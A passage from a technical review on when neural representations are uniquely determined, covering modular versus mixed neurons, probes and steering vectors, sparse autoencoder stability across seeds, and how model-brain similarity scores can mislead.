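| Dataset | Columns at right angles | Columns with a dot product of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | Modular | Mixed |
| Hexagon | Mixed | Modular |

In the hexagon, the light and the tone are never both up or both down. When the columns are at right angles, this favours neurons that respond to the sum of the two, because they need only small constants. A negative dot product makes the weight penalty favour neurons that respond to the difference instead, and in the hexagon the two effects cancel well enough to leave the neurons modular. The corners favour neither sum nor difference, so there the weight penalty produces mixing. Dorrell and colleagues found both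 changes in their simulations, from mixed to modular in the hexagon and from modular to mixed in the corners.

They describe the theorem as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, in which only one of the two factors must be nonnegative. Earlier results gave only sufficient conditions. Donoho and Stodden required the data to surround a fixed round cone, and Huang and colleagues used a similar requirement in 2013. According to Dorrell and colleagues, Hu and Huang (2023) ensure that dictionary learning has a unique answer by requiring a version of the dataset with permuted signs to spread around a unit ball. The cone and the ball are the same for every mixing matrix, whereas the ellipse in the new theorem changes with K and the covariance of the sources.

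The comparison is imperfect because the earlier conditions guarantee that no other factorisation fits the constraints, whereas Theorem 1 allows many to fit and determines whether the one with the lowest energy recovers the sources. The theorem is exact because the energy penalty selects among these factorisations, and a different penalty would lead to a different ellipse.

### Class labels instead of reconstruction

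A classifier only has to give the right label probabilities, not reproduce its inputs. Zhou and Klindt prove that its neurons can still become modular in the setting where they derived log-linear labels. There the latent variables are independent and exponentially distributed within each class, and the product of their means is the same for every class. Every latent variable affects the labels, and the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are latent variables, with nonnegative activity. Among the networks with the lowest classification loss and a fixed amount of variance within classes, consider the one with the least mean squared activity. Each of its neurons is proportional to a different latent variable.

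The proof starts from linear recovery, which at this number of neurons gives z = As with an invertible A. No entry of A can be negative, because if only one latent variable is large, the neurons' activities are proportional to a single column of A. An exponential variable's variance equals the square of its mean. If C is the fixed variance within classes, a modular population therefore has a mean squared activity of C + C, and mixing adds

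2 Σⱼ Σᵢ<ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ⟨rᵢrₖ⟩

where rᵢ is the mean of latent variable i within a class and the brackets average over classes. No term can be negative, so the minimum is 2C. To reach it, each row of A must have a single nonzero entry, and because A is invertible, no two rows can use the same column.

For example, suppose three classes have means (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). If each neuron copies one latent variable, C is 3.5 and the mean squared activity is 7. If neuron 1 instead fires at 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂ and neuron 2 at 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂, the variance within classes is still 3.5, but the mean squared activity rises to 8.92.

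As in the theorem for independent sources, fixing the variance prevents a network from endlessly shrinking all its activity and enlarging its readout weights. Without this constraint, no optimal network would exist.

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem in the simulations that had confirmed linear recovery, which used five latent variables, 100 classes and a nonlinear map from latent variables to inputs. This time they measured the average correlation between the latent variables and their best-matching neurons. Single neurons aligned with latent variables only in networks with ReLU outputs trained on exponential latent variables, and the alignment was slow. Without weight decay, three of ten runs reached a correlation of 0.90 within a million updates, taking a median of 640,000. With weight decay of 0.03, all ten runs reached it, taking a median of 133,500 updates.

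They then varied one assumption at a time, keeping the weight decay at 0.03 except in the last row:

| Change | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Product of means differs strongly between classes | 0.66, or 0.96 with an affine readout |
| Latent variables correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.97 |
| Gamma or Weibull distributions | 0.99 or 0.98 |
| Log-normal distributions | 0.67 |
| Signs of 10% of latent values reversed | 0.77 |
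| Signs of half the latent values reversed | 0.05 |
| Linear output, so that activity can be negative | 0.97 |
| No weight decay | 0.83 |

The sign of the latent variables matters most. The result for linear outputs is puzzling because the proof requires nonnegative activity. Weight decay alone cannot explain it, because rotating a linear output layer together with its readout leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The optimiser may be responsible, since it adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the neurons' axes. If so, finding aligned neurons in a network does not show that nonnegativity and energy cost caused the alignment.

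### How the assumptions compare

| Theorem | Sources | Why the code is linear | When neurons are modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittington and colleagues | Independent, with equal symmetric ranges | Assumed | Always |
| Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues | Any finite dataset | Assumed | If the sources spread widely enough |
| *Convex Efficient Coding*, Theorem 1 | Any finite dataset, mixed linearly | Assumed | If they spread widely enough for the mixing matrix |
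| Zhou and Klindt | Exponential within each class | Proved from the labels | Always |

Only Zhou and Klindt derive linearity, so their inputs can be nonlinear functions of the latent variables. But they need to know much more about how the latent variables are distributed, and the layer must have no spare neurons. The counterexample to the uncorrected theorem represents two sources with four neurons, and the two spare dimensions let the population replace heavily penalized constants with nonlinear responses. With only two neurons, exact linear readout would have forced the code to be linear. The last layer of an ordinary classifier usually has many spare neurons, so Zhou and Klindt's theorem seldom applies to it directly.

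### Other reasons for mixed neurons

According to these theories, neurons mix variables to save energy when some combinations never occur. An older and more widely held explanation is that mixing makes a population more useful. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that prefrontal neurons combine task variables nonlinearly so that a linear readout can compute whatever categories a task requires.

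For example, suppose one neuron fires at 1 when a light is on, another fires at 1 when a tone is on, and the animal must respond when exactly one signal is on. No linear readout of these two neurons can do this, because a readout that gives 0 for neither signal and 1 for each alone must give 2 for both. Adding a third neuron that fires at 1 only when both are on makes a linear readout possible, with weights of 1, 1 and −2. Adding neurons that respond to weighted sums of the light and the tone would not help, because every linear readout of them is still linear in the two signals. The mixed neurons in the diamond example therefore save energy but don't make any new linear readouts possible.

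The two accounts assume different targets. In the autoencoder theorems, the readout has to produce only the sources, or linear mixtures of them. If "exactly one signal" is also a target, a population of only linear modular neurons cannot produce it, whatever the energy cost. Whittington and colleagues suggest that animals trained for a long time on a few types of trial may treat each type as a separate category, which would favour neurons that encode particular combinations of variables. They also suggest that tasks requiring new combinations of familiar variables favour modular neurons.

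Nonlinear mixing alone is not evidence for the flexible-readout account. In the pixel task, the only targets were the two numbers, yet cutting off corners still produced units that mixed them nonlinearly. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues still accept that flexible readout probably explains much of the mixing in areas such as the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body.

A neuron can also appear to mix several variables because the analysis leaves out the one it encodes. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track its displacement from three objects. In half the simulated rooms the objects were placed at random, and in the other half they lay along a line, so their positions were correlated but range independent. Each unit encoded one object, as the theory predicts. When the researchers analysed the units using only two of the objects, those that encoded the third appeared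 to respond to a mixture of the other two.

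## What the results mean for artificial networks

Interpretability researchers infer from a trained network's activity what the network represents, which directions carry which features and what single units do. Each inference requires some part of the representation to be determined. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, worked out the largest class of transformations that leaves each common measurement unchanged:

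| What may remain free | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| Invertible linear map | Number of dimensions the activity spans, whether two subspaces intersect, canonical correlations |
| Rotation and overall scale | Angles, directions of greatest variance, nearest neighbours, centred kernel alignment |
| Rotation | Lengths, distances, the strength of an intervention, an autoencoder's reconstruction error |
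| Reordering and changes of sign | The sparsity of a code |

Each row also preserves the measurements in the rows above it. For example, the function a network computes determines the angle between two features only if all networks that compute this function have representations that match up to rotation and scale. The theorem about equal probabilities guarantees a match only up to an invertible linear map, which can change angles.

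### Probes

A successful linear probe shows that a quantity is linearly decodable from a layer, but not that the network uses it. A probe can read ν(s), the part of an optimal classifier's last layer that the readout ignores. For example, a classifier of cats, dogs and birds might encode the lighting in a direction the readout ignores. A probe may then decode the lighting perfectly, even though erasing it from the layer wouldn't change any label probability. Another network with the same label probabilities might not encode the lighting at all.

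In earlier layers, we can't tell which directions matter by inspecting one readout, because many later computations use the activity in those layers. We have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

Marconato and colleagues connect probing to behaviour by using the model's own answers as the target. Suppose a language model receives the text "All roads lead to Rome", followed by the question "Is the text written in English?", and assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". In their definition, the model can be linearly probed for this question if a single linear map of its activity after the text alone, followed by a softmax, reproduces the relative probabilities of the two answers for every text.

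This works if adding the question changes the activity by an affine map, z(text + question) = Bz(text) + b, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. Marconato and colleagues call this relational linearity. They prove that either all models with the same next-token probabilities have it or none do, provided that it involves only directions that affect the output. If the models have equal width and satisfy the diversity condition, the reason is simple. A second model has activity z′ = Az, so

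z′(text + question) = ABA⁻¹z′(text) + Ab

which is again affine.

This is a stronger guarantee than most probing studies have, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. In a standard transformer, the last-layer activity after the text, which the probe reads, serves only to predict the next token. Later positions draw on earlier layers and never receive this activity, so the model can't be computing its answer from it, however well the probe predicts that answer.

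### Defining a representation by its readout

The gap between decodable and used information would matter less if a representation were whatever can be recovered from the activity, as Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) argue in *Readout Representation*. They define activity h as representing a signal s, relative to a chosen readout, if the readout returns s when applied to h, regardless of what caused h.

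The main argument for defining representation by the readout is that it allows for error. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. If activity represents whatever caused it, the person's visual cortex represented a rope and there was no error. But if the person's report is the readout, the activity wrongly represented a snake. The definition also covers dreams, since a decoder trained on waking activity can detect a dog in a sleeper's brain activity when the sleeper sees nothing.

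On this view, much of the freedom the theorems describe no longer counts as ambiguity. In the light-and-tone example, when the target is the number of signals, the activities (5, 0), (0, 5), (1, 4) and every other point on the line through them all represent "one signal".

Onoo and colleagues measured how large such sets of activities are in trained networks. They added noise to a layer's activity and searched for the input whose activity came closest to the noisy version. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they recovered images almost perfectly from activity that correlated at only 0.3 with the original. They also recovered text well from the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m. Recovery from GPT-2 was much less accurate, though above chance.

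The definition handles error well, but its results depend on the choice of readout. The readout in these experiments has access to the whole network and runs it repeatedly on candidate inputs, which no later layer does. It can also average over many units. One VGG19 layer has about 800,000, so a correlation of 0.3 is hundreds of times what chance would produce. Onoo and colleagues give a similar explanation, using a model of 100 neurons that encode a single number redundantly. The experiments show that the input can still be recovered, but not whether the network's later layers would treat the noisy activity as the same image. Testing that requires using the network's own output as the readout.

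The definition identifies the information a network uses if we choose the readout that the network itself uses. But if an investigator may choose any readout, the definition requires only that the information be decodable, and the lighting probe counts as a discovery about the classifier. Either way, the definition doesn't settle whether two features are at right angles or whether a unit has its own role, because activities with very different geometry can support the same readout.

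### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers often treat a probe's weights as the direction in which a network represents a feature. They also steer networks by adding a vector to the activity, for instance to make a language model answer in French. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of m numbers, but Yao and colleagues point out that they transform differently. If an invertible map A turns one network's activity into another's, a steering vector v becomes Av. A probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same values as before.

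The two classifiers of cats, dogs and birds from the discussion of equal probabilities show the difference. They give identical probabilities, and the map from one's representation to the other's adds neuron 2's activity to neuron 1's.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the log-odds of cat | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for the log-odds of dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between the probes | 90° | 135° |
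| Vector that raises only cat, by 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Vector that raises only dog, by 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between the vectors | 90° | 45° |

An investigator who looked only at the second network's probes would conclude that cat and dog are opposed, while one who looked only at its steering vectors would conclude that they are related. Neither relationship is a property of the function, since the first network computes the same function with cat and dog at right angles in both its probes and its steering vectors. Using the second network's cat probe, (1, −1), as a steering vector would also be a mistake, because adding it raises the log-odds of cat by 2 but lowers those of dog by 1.

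A probe can be nearly perpendicular to its own steering vector. If the map added ten times neuron 2's activity, the cat probe would be (1, −10), at 84 degrees to the cat steering vector, while the steering vectors for cat and dog would be only 6 degrees apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that both effects can occur in general, and that they disappear if all probes and steering vectors have lengths close to 1. In the example, each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own steering vector. This product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so if both lengths are near 1, the angle must be near zero. The probe (1, −10) has a length of about 10. Penalties on activity and readout weights, which can fix the geometry up to rotation, discourage such long vectors.

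Erasing a feature also depends on the geometry. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then either added the resulting vector to the activity or removed the activity's component along it. Adding such a vector has the same effect in all networks related by a linear map, as long as we transform the vector too, but removing a component can have different effects. For example, if we remove the component along (1, 0), which raises only cat in both networks, photo 1 ends up with activity (0, 1) in both, but the first network gives cat a probability of 0.21 and the second 0.09.

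The data can also make a probe ambiguous. As Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, if French texts in a dataset were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could include information about gender. They instead start from the label vectors of token pairs such as "king" and "queen". If the vector differences within these pairs all point the same way, their common direction gives the log-odds within each pair, up to a positive factor, and doesn't depend on how often the two concepts occur together.

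### Angles between features

Park and colleagues point out that training gives no preferred way to measure angles. An invertible map can change the ordinary dot product between two label vectors while leaving every probability unchanged, so there is no obvious reason for the dot product to reflect meaning.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on how concepts relate in meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal. To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption leads them to whiten the label vectors, or transform them to vary equally in all directions.

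Angles measured after whitening are the same in all equivalent networks. If the label vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, their covariance matrix C becomes ACAᵀ, and the whitened dot product uᵀC⁻¹v does not change. In both classifiers, the angle between "cat minus bird" and "dog minus bird" is 60 degrees after whitening.

However, this angle gives us no information about animals, because whitening turns any three label vectors in two dimensions into an equilateral triangle, as long as they don't lie on one line. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to later work on hierarchies of concepts. That work had found that related concepts are orthogonal and that categories such as animals form simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles. The paper argues that these results are trivially true in spaces with so many dimensions.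 In its experiments, randomly assembled concepts also formed simplices, and whitened random vectors had the same geometry as those of a trained model.

The same difficulty affects the more recent *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), which introduces another inner product and tests it on activity evoked by 128 entities from the database Wikidata, in several layers of several language models. Angles between the entities were systematically shifted away from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product, but centred near 90 degrees under the new one. This centring is weak evidence because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. The most similar pairs were still mostly related in meaning, which is more informative. Park and colleagues also have evidence from a test that random vectors should fail. In theory, their inner product converts a direction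 found from word pairs into a steering vector for the same concept, and their experiments with the language model LLaMA-2 supported this.

A network's architecture can determine angles even where its loss doesn't. LLaMA-2 and many other language models rescale the last activity vector to a standard length before the readout. (Each coordinate is then multiplied by a learned factor, which we can count as part of the readout.) If two such networks of equal width satisfy the diversity condition and give the same probabilities, the map between their rescaled vectors must preserve the standard length. With sufficiently varied inputs, only rotations and reflections do this, as in the DIET networks whose representations had length 1. Ordinary angles are then determined, although they still need not reflect meaning. The argument requires exactly equal probabilities, since Nielsen and colleagues show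 that networks with nearly equal probabilities can have very dissimilar representations.

### Parallel directions

Some geometric claims don't depend on an inner product. A linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so "easy" can differ from "easiest" in the same direction as "lucky" from "luckiest" in every equivalent network. Marconato and colleagues show that these two differences are parallel, in the directions that affect the output probabilities, exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context.

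Outside those directions, equivalent models can distort the vectors in any way. Marconato and colleagues therefore find it puzzling that researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the directions of greatest variance, without first removing the directions that don't affect the output. Large distortions would dominate such plots and hide the pattern, so the distortions are probably small in trained models. Either these models happen to satisfy the diversity condition or training favours solutions with little distortion. The theorem doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

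### Units and preferred bases

A claim about a single unit depends on the layer having a preferred basis, meaning that its axes differ from other directions. Layers of ReLU units have one because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. For the summed inputs (1, −1), two ReLU units give (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply the ReLUs and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Reordering and positive rescaling of the units are the only changes of basis that give the same result before or after the ReLUs for all inputs.

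In a transformer's residual stream, by contrast, the computation gives no single coordinate a special role. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to through weight matrices. We can therefore rotate everything written to it and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads it, without changing the network's output. Rescaling the vector to a standard length doesn't interfere, because rotations preserve length, provided we move the learned scale factors into the next matrix. If the network also subtracts the mean over coordinates, only rotations that leave one direction fixed will work. Training might still favour the axes, for instance through the optimiser, but that would need separate evidence.

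Even the angles between vectors have no fixed meaning inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one position use information from others. The head compares positions by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Yao and colleagues note that applying any invertible map to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves these products unchanged. Rotary position encodings, which many models use, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. KeyDiff may work well in practice, but it could discard different tokens in a model rewritten this way, even though the rewritten model computes exactly the same function.

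Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact regardless of the alternatives, but they say this fact concerns those weights and the training that produced them. Researchers must show that the geometry recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. This is true even when the network has a preferred basis. Such a basis makes a statement about unit 7 meaningful within one network, but unit 7 may still mix several variables, and a second run may contain no unit like it.

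### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders may provide a substitute for a preferred basis, since the elements of the learned dictionary can be treated as units. The known conditions for a unique dictionary cannot practically be met at realistic sizes, so only experiments can show whether two training runs produce the same elements.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 elements, trained on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their elements across seeds. The elements also varied with the seed in other layers, in two more language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest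 coefficients, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the dictionary as a useful decomposition, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which elements recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 elements of which 64 could be active at a time. An element counted as recurring in another run if that run contained an element with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an element recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most elements were near one of the extremes, recurring almost everywhere or almost nowhere:

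| | Stable elements | Unstable elements |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other runs in which they recur | At least 95% | At most 5% |
| Average share of tokens that activate them | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective rank, as a share of the layer's dimensions | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

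Removing the unstable elements also harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing the stable ones. This held even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable elements, to compensate for their being active less often.

The 30% and the 75% are not directly comparable, because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ. The threshold of 0.7 is also generous, since it allows matching elements to be about 45 degrees apart, where each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Such a match is far better than chance in 768 dimensions, but much weaker than the agreement up to order and scale that the uniqueness theorems describe.

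Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs learn different bases for the same region of activity. If GPT-2 uses a plane to represent something, several sets of directions may describe that plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set a run learns. In an artificial dataset with features confined to a few dimensions, the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. For GPT-2, the overlap between subspaces is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable elements by their direction provides better evidence. It performed almost as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of up to about 0.73.

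One option is to keep only the stable elements. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the elements from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Longer training made some elements less stable again, which suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruction.

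Recurrence shows that models agree, though, not that they have recovered the truth. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who obtained plausible explanations even for autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. All 96 runs also used the same GPT-2, so they provide no evidence about a second language model. If an invertible map related the second model's activity to GPT-2's, we could transform the dictionary along with the activity and keep the same codes. But, as Yao and colleagues point out, the map would also stretch the reconstruction errors, and the autoencoder's loss would weigh them differently. Unless the map is a rotation, the dictionary that minimises the loss can therefore differ between two equivalent models, even if the seed has no effect.

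### Looking for the same unit in another system

Single units can also be compared across networks without an autoencoder. Zhou and Klindt reason that if two systems each recover the same latent variables in single units, a unit that cleanly encodes one variable should have a counterpart in the other system, but a unit that mixes variables may not.

Nobody knows the true latent variables of photographs or text, so researchers used a stand-in, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score of Zimmermann and colleagues. It measures how well a unit's response to new inputs can be predicted from their similarity to inputs that drive it strongly or weakly. The researchers then tested whether units with higher scores had closer counterparts in the other system, measuring closeness by each unit's largest absolute correlation with any unit in that system.

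Across the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the association was positive in all twelve comparisons among four vision models (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and DINOv2), counting each pair in both directions. It was positive but weaker for three language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama), which each received the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia one at a time. The interpretability score for the language models relied on word similarities from GPT-2's embeddings, so the score for GPT-2 was not fully independent of the model itself.

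Zhou and Klindt also used recordings from two macaques that had viewed the same 3,200 images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area.

| Units scored for interpretability | Counterparts sought in | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 neurons of Tito | 58 neurons of Chabo | 0.158 | 0.099 |
| 58 neurons of Chabo | 110 neurons of Tito | 0.135 | 0.312 |

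Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level. Zhou and Klindt suggest that the unequal numbers of candidate neurons explain the weaker result for Chabo, but the smaller sample is enough to explain its higher p-value. With 58 neurons, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant, and with 110 neurons, about 0.19. Interpretability accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in how well neurons match. The two rows aren't independent evidence, because both use the same correlations between the two animals' neurons. Noise could also produce a positive association, since an unreliable recording makes a neuron look less interpretable and lowers its correlation with every other neuron.

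The results for vision models are consistent enough to need an explanation, but the theorem on modular neurons does not obviously provide one. The theorem allows no spare neurons, and ResNet-50 has more than a thousand of them. The units from the two vision transformers are coordinates of a residual stream, where the architecture creates hardly any preferred basis. Networks trained on similar images may instead all develop some units for conspicuous categories such as dogs or faces, which are easy to interpret and match. This simpler explanation makes the same prediction as the theorem. A positive association between interpretability and matching is also compatible with poor matches overall, because it only shows that more interpretable units tend to match better than others. Agreement up to permutation would require the best-matching units to be nearly identical.

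## What the results mean for recorded neural populations

Neuroscientists often compare whole populations because this doesn't require matching individual neurons. One common method is linear regression, which predicts each neuron's activity in one population from a weighted sum of the activities in the other. Another is representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two populations' similarity matrices. Researchers often take a high score on either as evidence that the two populations process information similarly.

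### Similar activity and similar function

Braun and colleagues tested this inference in simulations of two-layer linear networks. They changed each network's weights in random steps that preserved its function, and along the way compared hidden activity between networks that computed the same function and between networks that computed different ones. They did this for least-squares solutions, whose hidden activity is nearly arbitrary, and for the two kinds of minimum-norm solution, whose similarity matrices are unique.

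Regression scores were only slightly higher on average when two networks computed the same function, but they differed greatly with the type of solution. Least-squares networks predicted other networks well, even those that computed a different function, while minimum-norm networks predicted least-squares networks badly, even when both computed the same function. This is because a least-squares network can carry input directions that are irrelevant to its own task, which helps to predict networks that use those directions. Minimum-norm networks discard directions irrelevant to their task, so they can't predict activity that depends on them.

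The light-and-tone task gives the same pattern. Population A is the original recording, in which one neuron responds to the light and the other to the tone, and its target is the number of signals. Population B has the same target but uses as little energy as possible, so all its neurons fire in proportion to the number of signals. Population C's target is the light minus the tone, and its neurons vary only with that difference.

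| Predicting population | Predicted population | Same target? | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | 100% |
| A | C | No | 100% |
| B | A | Yes | 50% |
| B | C | No | 0% |

An investigator who used A as the predictor would find B and C equally similar to it, although only B has the same target.

Similarity analysis had a related problem, because the correlation rose and fell unpredictably whenever a comparison included a least-squares network, as the weights drifted without changing any network's function. The correlation between two minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but it was imperfect if they minimised different norms, even when they computed the same function. Braun and colleagues present these simulations as illustrations and note that the exact scores depend on the task and settings.

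Nonlinear networks can also change their internal activity substantially while their outputs barely change. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of trained networks along directions that barely affect the output, and corrected the remaining output errors after each step. They used this method to make a vision transformer's activity as unlike the original as possible, as measured by centred kernel alignment. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1%. Yet when each network was compared with the original by its most similar pair of layers, the modified transformer matched less well than seven other trained networks and an untrained one.

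They also steered the transformer towards a larger one, which raised their average similarity from 0.78 to 0.96. The smaller network's predictions stayed the same on 96% of the images used to hold its output steady and on about 90% of new images. Its output was therefore only approximately fixed, but such small changes can hardly account for such large changes in similarity.

### Drift

The same freedom lets a population's activity change over time while behaviour stays the same. Experiments in several species and brain regions have found that neural responses to a familiar stimulus or place gradually change, which is called representational drift. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden activity and kept it fixed while the network's weights moved among solutions. The decoder's error soon rose, although the network's own output remained correct.

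Suppose the response to the light in the light-and-tone task drifts from (5, 0) to (8, 4), the response to the tone drifts from (0, 5) to (2, 6), and the response to both signals together becomes (10, 10). A decoder with the old weights (0.2, 0.2) now outputs 2.4, 1.6 and 4 instead of the correct counts of 1, 1 and 2. The network can still count correctly if its readout has changed to (0.05, 0.15). If the response to the light had only drifted to (4, 1), the old weights would still work, because that change lies in the null space of the readout.

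If behaviour is stable but a fixed decoder fails, either the downstream weights have adjusted or the decoder relied on directions that the brain's own readout doesn't use. Experimenters usually can't tell which, because they don't know the brain's readout.

Activity can also keep changing while a network holds a single memory. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember three binary values. The trained networks held the eight possible memories at eight fixed points. After the researchers moved one network's weights through nearly equivalent solutions, the fixed points disappeared. Its hidden activity then kept changing during the memory period, mostly within the null space of the readout, while the output stayed constant. Unstable activity in a recording is therefore weak evidence that a brain area does not hold a memory.

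### Choosing between models of the brain

Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) noticed that very different architectures get almost the same score. In three of the four visual areas they examined, the standard deviation of scores across networks was only about 0.02. Either these networks model the brain equally well or the score doesn't capture the differences between them.

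To find out which, the researchers replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. The six candidates included convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, but was usually trained from different starting weights. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each target layer while the networks processed 3,200 images of rendered objects, without the noise of a real experiment.

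Regression identified the right architecture for most layers but not all. For some layers of ResNet18, for example, the best predictor was CORnet-S, so an investigator would have inferred recurrent connections that ResNet18 doesn't have. Centred kernel alignment identified the right candidate every time, though some wrong ones scored nearly as high. The margin grew when the comparison included every unit in the target layer.

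In practice, no candidate will have exactly the brain's architecture. Han and colleagues therefore removed the exact match and tested whether the scores could at least distinguish two broad classes, 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers. For three target networks, the classes did not differ significantly in 15 layers with kernel alignment and in ten with regression.

Photographs and rendered objects identified the target better than images of texture and noise did, even for early layers. The comparison is not quite fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds.

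Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts the brain about as well as it predicts a second AlexNet. If a network predicts another network with the same architecture no better than it predicts the brain, a higher brain-prediction score would be weak evidence that its architecture is right. This finding is consistent with the theorem about equal probabilities, which guarantees a linear match only for the layer that the readout uses.

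Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) later traced much of this mismatch to the activation function in a modified AlexNet. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, they trained several copies of the network from different starting weights, using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as the activation function. In each layer, the copies' summed inputs were almost linearly related, but their activities after softplus were much less so.

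For example, suppose a unit in one copy receives summed inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in another copy receives 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns the first set into the second. But softplus turns the first unit's inputs into activities of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the second unit's into 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13. The first unit's activity changes more in the second step and the second unit's changes more in the first, so no straight line relates them. Thobani and colleagues therefore undo the softplus, fit a linear map and apply the softplus again. This method predicted one copy's activity from another's nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples.

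They propose, as a general rule, comparing a model with a brain using the strictest class of mappings that relates two brains as accurately as possible. In recordings from 31 mice, an approximate version of the softplus method predicted one animal's responses from the others' better than linear regression did. In human brain scans, linear regression did best. Matching individual units did worst in both datasets.

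The same rule implies that regression should run in both directions, since either of two brains can serve as the predictor. This can reveal a difference that one direction misses. In the example above, population A predicts B perfectly, but B explains only half the variance in A. Thobani and colleagues applied this to networks trained with a penalty that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex do. Networks with and without the penalty predicted human brain scans about equally well. But the scans predicted some networks clearly better than others, and did best on those with a moderate penalty.

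The reverse regression can also fail because the experimenter recorded too few neurons, a problem Thobani and colleagues leave for later work. They judged their mappings partly by how well the mappings distinguished brain areas or layers. A mapping that does this well might still fail Han and colleagues' test, which is to distinguish architectures.

Noise limits all these scores. If half of the variance in a neuron's recorded responses is noise, even a perfect model of its average response will correlate with them at only 0.71. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) warns that without an estimate of this limit, a score confounds the quality of the model with the reliability of the data. Differences between models can also be small compared with the variation among neurons. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) found that regression scores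 for 141 neurons in area MT, which processes visual motion, gave only a weak signal for choosing between models.

A model's brain score can change even when its function hardly changes. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues used their method to raise one model's Brain-Score from 0.618 to 0.719. This gain of 0.10 was larger than the spread across different models, which was 0.075. A ranking of models by brain score may therefore depend on which of many nearly equivalent solutions each training run reached.

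### Grid cells and rewards

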